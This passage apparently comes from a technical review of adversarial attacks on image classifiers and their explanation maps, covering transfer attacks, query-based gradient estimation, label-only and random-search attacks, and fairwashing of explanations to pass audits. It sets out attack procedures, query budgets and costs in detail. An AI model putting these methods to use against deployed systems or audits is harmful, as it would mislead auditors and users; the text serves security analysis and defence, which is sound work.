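Theft and carelessness can also expose closed models, and insiders can attack them without breaking in. Raff and colleagues cite a facial recognition company whose badly configured web service left its code and training data open to anyone. They regard robust training as a second line of defence against such leaks, after ordinary computer security.

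The model's owner is the most plausible attacker of its explanations. An outsider has to find out which explanation method the auditor or doctor uses, while an owner often supplies the explanation along with the model. An owner may also have a motive, such as passing an audit. It is unknown how many owners have tried this.

### Documented incidents

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or computing gradients. Later papers repeat this conclusion, but elShehaby and Matrawy, for example, cite Apruzzese and colleagues rather than searching again. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues made the slightly weaker claim that there were "very few cases" of real adversaries using gradient attacks to harm a production system.

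Raff and colleagues reviewed case studies from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and well-known papers that described their attacks as practical. Many were demonstrations by researchers. The clearest case of deliberate harm was a fraud against a Chinese government tax system, in which criminals obtained $77 million. They got past its facial recognition with stolen photos and deepfakes rather than adversarial perturbations.

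Neither search found a real-world attack on an explanation, and no one seems to have documented one since. All the explanation attacks described so far were experiments.

An absence of reported attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because an adversarial example can pass for an ordinary mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues conceded that they could not prove that real attackers don't compute gradients, and called for forensic methods to detect when they do. Attacks on explanations would be even harder to notice. When the prediction stays correct, there is no error to investigate, and a successfully fairwashed model looks like a fair one that has passed its audit. To detect such an attack, an investigator would need a saved copy of the explanation and something to compare it with, such as an explanation map from a second method.

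The cost of an attack may also be changing. In a comment that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, not computing an adversarial example. AI systems can now do some of this kind of engineering. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding, from September 2026, that a Chinese open-weight model could build complete software exploits on its own. Criminals might use such models to automate gradient attacks, or just to send more of the usual phishing pages.

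## Can the attacks work without access to the model's internals?

An attacker who can't read a model's weights can still attack it in two ways. A transfer attack uses gradients from another network, while a query attack uses the target's outputs to estimate how to change the input. Both work well against the predictions of undefended image classifiers, but there is much less evidence that they work against explanations.

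### Attacks computed on a stand-in

A transfer attack works if the stand-in network and the target respond to similar changes, and the linear example for FGSM gives a rough idea of how similar they need to be. In that example, an attacker who knew the signs of all 10,000 weights could raise the score by 10. If the attacker has only a stand-in whose weights match the target's signs for 60% of the inputs, 6,000 changes raise the target's score and 4,000 lower it, for a net gain of 2. This is a fifth of the white-box result but still 20 times the typical effect of random noise.

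Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried this on a network that another company hosted. They uploaded MNIST digits to MetaMind, which trained a classifier automatically and returned only labels. They then built a stand-in as follows:

1. Collect a few digits and ask the target to label them.
2. Train a small network on the answers.
3. Make a new image from each old one by moving every pixel by 0.1 along the sign of the stand-in's gradient.
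4. Ask the target to label the new images, add them to the training set, and return to step 2.

Step 3 produces images in the directions where the stand-in's output changes fastest, so their labels reveal more about the target's decision boundaries. Images of random noise had not worked. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times, which gave them 6,400 labelled images.

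The resulting stand-in classified only 67.00% of the MNIST test digits correctly. But when the researchers attacked it using FGSM with a budget of 0.3, MetaMind's network misclassified 78.72% of the altered digits. The figure was 84.24% when the stand-in started from 150 real MNIST digits. A model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% of the examples made for it, and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94%. The method also gets around gradient masking, since it never uses the target's gradient. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of the stand-in and the target were correlated, which fits the linear argument.

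The success rate depends heavily on the size of the perturbation. In a version of the experiment with a target on the researchers' own computer, 22.35% of the examples worked at a perturbation budget of 0.25 and 85.22% at 0.5. The stand-in's architecture also matters. At a budget of 0.4, success ranged from 43.48% to 75.74% across nine architectures, and the most successful stand-in had the same architecture as the target. This 32-point gap is substantial, although Papernot and colleagues called the architecture's influence limited.

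Targeted attacks transfer much less well than untargeted ones. *ZOO* (2017) repeated the stand-in method with FGSM, using the same architecture for the stand-in and the target model. On MNIST, 40.6% of untargeted attacks succeeded, compared with only 7.5% of targeted ones. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 76.1% and 11.5%.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) point out in *Contract And Conquer* that fitting a perturbation closely to one network can also make it transfer less well. A minimal perturbation ends just past the stand-in's boundary, and the target's boundary may be slightly farther away. Attackers using the Carlini–Wagner method therefore require a wider margin. Even with such a margin, untargeted transfer attacks in the *ZOO* experiments succeeded only 33.3% of the time on MNIST and 25.3% on CIFAR-10.

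Inputs that researchers optimised on open language models have also affected closed ones. Later work found this transfer unreliable, with success varying widely between models.

### Estimating the gradient from answers

A query attack doesn't need a stand-in model, but estimating the gradient by changing one input value at a time takes many queries. Moving each value both up and down gives a more accurate estimate than moving it in one direction, but takes two queries per value. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image has 150,528 values, so estimating one gradient this way takes 301,056 queries, and 40 steps of PGD would take about 12 million.

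*ZOO* limits each step to 256 queries by updating only 128 values at a time. It also searches for a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the image. For Inception v3, this leaves 3,072 numbers to find instead of 268,203. With at most 384,000 queries per image, the attack changed the predicted class of 88.9% of 150 ImageNet images. The perturbations were about three times as long as those of the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack. Getting the network to classify a picture of a bagel as a grand piano took about 3.9 million queries.

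Testing random directions is cheaper than testing pixels one by one. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, added and subtracted patterns of random noise $u_i$ and combined the results:

$$\nabla f(x) \approx \frac{1}{2n\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[f(x + \sigma u_i) - f(x - \sigma u_i)\big]\, u_i$$

Here $f$ is the target's score for one class and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. A pattern counts positively in the sum if it raises the score and negatively if it lowers it.

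With $n$ patterns and $d$ input values, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is only about $\sqrt{n/d}$ when $n$ is much smaller than $d$. For the same colour image, 5,000 patterns give a cosine of 0.18, so a perturbation along the estimate would move a linear score 18% as far as one of equal length along the true gradient. The estimate takes a thirtieth of the queries needed for the true gradient. It is often good enough, because perturbations much smaller than the usual budget already fool an undefended network.

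Ilyas and colleagues used these estimates in PGD to make Inception v3 output a randomly chosen class, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The last column uses the price that one commercial image service charged at the time, $2.40 per 1,000 queries:

| What the target returns | Success rate | Median queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top class and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
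| The top class only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

When the target returns only its top class, the attack starts from an image of the desired class and gradually blends in the original. As a substitute for the missing probability, it adds noise to the image many times and counts how often the model still returns the desired label. Each noisy copy requires another query, so the attack needs far more queries when the scores are hidden. Ilyas and colleagues also carried out a targeted attack on Google's commercial image service, which returned scores for only a few classes, and those scores weren't probabilities.

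Other attacks that need only the label work directly on the decision boundary. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from an image that is already in the wrong class and moves towards the original in random steps. It discards any step that leaves the wrong class, but each discarded step still uses a query. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) uses fewer queries by estimating the direction of the gradient at the boundary. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the attack first finds the boundary by binary search between the original and an image in the wrong class. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The attack then makes small random changes from that point, which fall on both sides of the boundary, and uses their labels to estimate roughly which way the boundary faces.

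### Random search and reinforcement learning

Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the black-box part of AutoAttack, uses the model's scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes that raise or lower each value by the full budget. It then picks a random square and, in each colour channel, moves all its pixels to the upper or lower limit, keeping the change if it reduces the correct class's lead. The squares shrink during the search. The attack needs fewer queries because it uses nearly the whole budget at every step and because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to changes of this shape.

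*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) proposes an attack called RIBA, which learns more from each answer from the target. It stores every perturbation it has tried and how close each came to changing the class. A very small network, the critic, learns to predict this result for new perturbations. The attack can then improve its next attempt by following the critic's gradient, which requires no queries. It makes 120 such updates for each query to the target.

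Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square Attack on untargeted attacks, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet:

| Target | RIBA: success | Mean, median queries | Square Attack: success | Mean, median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 100% | 107, 50 | 100% | 147, 67 |
| Inception v3 (ImageNet) | 99.2% | 239, 66 | 99.6% | 221, 31 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (ImageNet) | 100% | 311, 79 | 99.9% | 204, 102 |

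RIBA is clearly better on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet results are mixed. Krone and colleagues emphasise that its median query count on the transformer is lower, though its mean is about 50% higher. RIBA was faster on the hardest images on Inception v3, but the high mean on the transformer suggests it was slower on the hardest images there. More importantly, both attacks usually need fewer than about 100 queries. About one in six practitioners in the survey by Grosse and colleagues limited outsiders to fewer than 100 queries, which would not have stopped the typical attack on CIFAR-10.

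Adversarial training also helps against query attacks. On a CIFAR-10 network ranked near the top of RobustBench, RIBA succeeded on 18% of 100 images, with a median of 414 queries. White-box PGD also succeeded on 18%. The lack of gradients evidently wasn't what mainly limited RIBA, though 100 images are too few to show that the two attacks are equally strong.

### A guarantee of success, under conditions

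Chistyakova and Pautov combine a stand-in model with queries to the target, and prove that under certain assumptions their attack must succeed within a fixed number of rounds. For each image they attack, they query the target for labels on about 300 similar images and train the stand-in on the labeled images. They then craft an adversarial example against the stand-in and test it on the target. If it doesn't fool the target, they add it to the training set with the target's label, retrain the stand-in, and search a smaller region around the failed example.

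The proof assumes that the stand-in learns every label with a margin of at least $m$, that its slope never exceeds $\gamma$, and that the attacker can always find an adversarial example for it. If the search starts with radius $\delta$ and each new radius is at most $t$ times the previous one, the attack succeeds after about

$$\frac{\ln(\gamma \delta / m)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

rounds at most. With the paper's values, $t = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.125$, and with $\gamma = 10$ and $m = 0.1$ as an illustration, this comes to about 250 rounds.

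According to the proof, the attack cannot keep failing indefinitely. After each failure, the attacker trains the stand-in to assign the failed example to the original class. If the failures continued until the search region was small enough, the stand-in's limited slope would prevent it from changing class anywhere in that region. This would contradict the proof's assumption that the attacker can always find an adversarial example for the stand-in, so the attack must succeed on the target before then.

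If the target has no adversarial example within the budget, one of the theorem's assumptions fails. Chistyakova and Pautov hope such a method could help regulators prove that a model isn't robust, but the theorem adds little to that proof. A regulator can't know in advance that the assumptions will hold for a given target, and any adversarial example the attack finds is enough proof without the theorem.

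In the experiments, the attack succeeded on all 100 images in each of eight settings, which covered two datasets, two kinds of network, and targets that returned labels or probabilities. On ImageNet it used 488 to 490 queries per image on average. About 300 of these went into the first training set and each later round tested ten examples, so the attack ran for only about 19 rounds. The success rate is therefore probably an experimental finding rather than a consequence of the theorem.

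The perturbations were also large. On ImageNet, the average ℓ∞ change was 0.12 to 0.17, or 31 to 42 levels on the 0–255 scale, while RIBA's budget was about 13 levels. GeoDA, an earlier attack that needs only labels, also succeeded on every ImageNet image, but its changes were 15% to 18% larger and it used slightly more queries.

Chistyakova and Pautov's comparison with Square Attack is hard to believe. They report that Square Attack fooled a vision transformer on only 26% of images within 500 queries, at a perturbation budget of 0.25. Krone and colleagues needed a median of 102 queries for a similar transformer at a fifth of that budget. The networks were not identical, but a larger budget should make the attack easier, so Chistyakova and Pautov probably didn't run Square Attack with suitable settings.

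### Changing an explanation through queries

*Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper, 2022) adapts the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues to work without gradients. Its method, AttaXAI, sends the service many noisy copies of the image and receives the class probabilities and explanation map for each. It scores the copies and moves the image towards the noise patterns that scored best, much as Ilyas and colleagues did for predictions. Because the attack never differentiates the map, it doesn't need to replace ReLU with softplus.

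Vitrack Tamam and colleagues tested five explanation methods (gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, LRP and DeepLIFT) on four pretrained classifiers, two for CIFAR-100 and two for ImageNet. For each combination of method and classifier, they used 100 random pairs of images and allowed 50,000 queries per attack, whereas Dombrowski and colleagues had used 1,500 gradient steps for most methods. Every image kept its predicted class, and Vitrack Tamam and colleagues describe the new maps as essentially identical to their targets in the examples they show.

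The averages are harder to interpret because the paper sets no threshold for success. On VGG-16 with ImageNet, the error between the new map and its target fell by about a third between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, while the squared difference between the altered image and the original more than tripled. The objective does not limit this difference. In many runs the map stopped improving after about 25,000 queries, so ending the attack there would often have given a similar map with a less altered image.

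Vitrack Tamam and colleagues conclude that gradient maps are the easiest to manipulate and guided backpropagation maps the hardest, but on Inception v3 guided backpropagation was among the easiest. They compared the methods by raw error, but Rieger and Hansen point out that maps from different methods have different levels of similarity even before an attack.

The attack depends on a service that returns an explanation with every answer. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues consider this realistic, but many services return only a prediction, and an outside attacker gets no feedback from explanations that only the operator's staff can see. LIME and SHAP need only the model's outputs, so an attacker who knew their settings could compute the maps without the operator's help, though each map would take many queries.

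A service that returns explanations may also make ordinary attacks easier. If it shows signed gradients for each pixel, one response gives the attacker the direction that *ZOO* would need hundreds of thousands of queries to estimate. Showing only absolute values hides the signs that FGSM needs but still reveals which pixels matter most.

### Do attacks on explanations transfer?

Without feedback from the service, the attacker has to rely on transfer, possibly without knowing which explanation method the service uses. The full results of Zhang and colleagues for ResNet-50 show how little a disguise made for one method helps with another. Each figure is the average distance between an attacked image's map and the original image's map:

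| Map the user sees | Plain PGD image | Disguised for gradient | Disguised for CAM | Disguised for MASK | Disguised for RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

A disguise always works best on the explanation method it was made for. It sometimes helps a little on other methods; for example, images disguised for CAM also have more normal maps under RTS. But images disguised for MASK had more abnormal maps than plain PGD images under all three other methods. An outside attacker who guesses the wrong method therefore has little control over the map.

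There is even less evidence about transfer between networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could train a stand-in classifier and derive a stand-in explanation from it, but they leave this for later work. Vitrack Tamam and colleagues also list transfer as an open question.

Attacks on explanations will probably transfer less well than attacks on predictions. An attacker needs a stand-in model whose gradient resembles the target's to change a prediction, but needs to know how the target's gradient will change to alter a gradient map. Two networks can give nearly the same answers while their gradients differ greatly. Attacks that only disrupt the map may transfer better than those that make it show a particular picture. The attacker can check with one query whether the target's prediction has stayed the same, but can check the map only if the service returns it.
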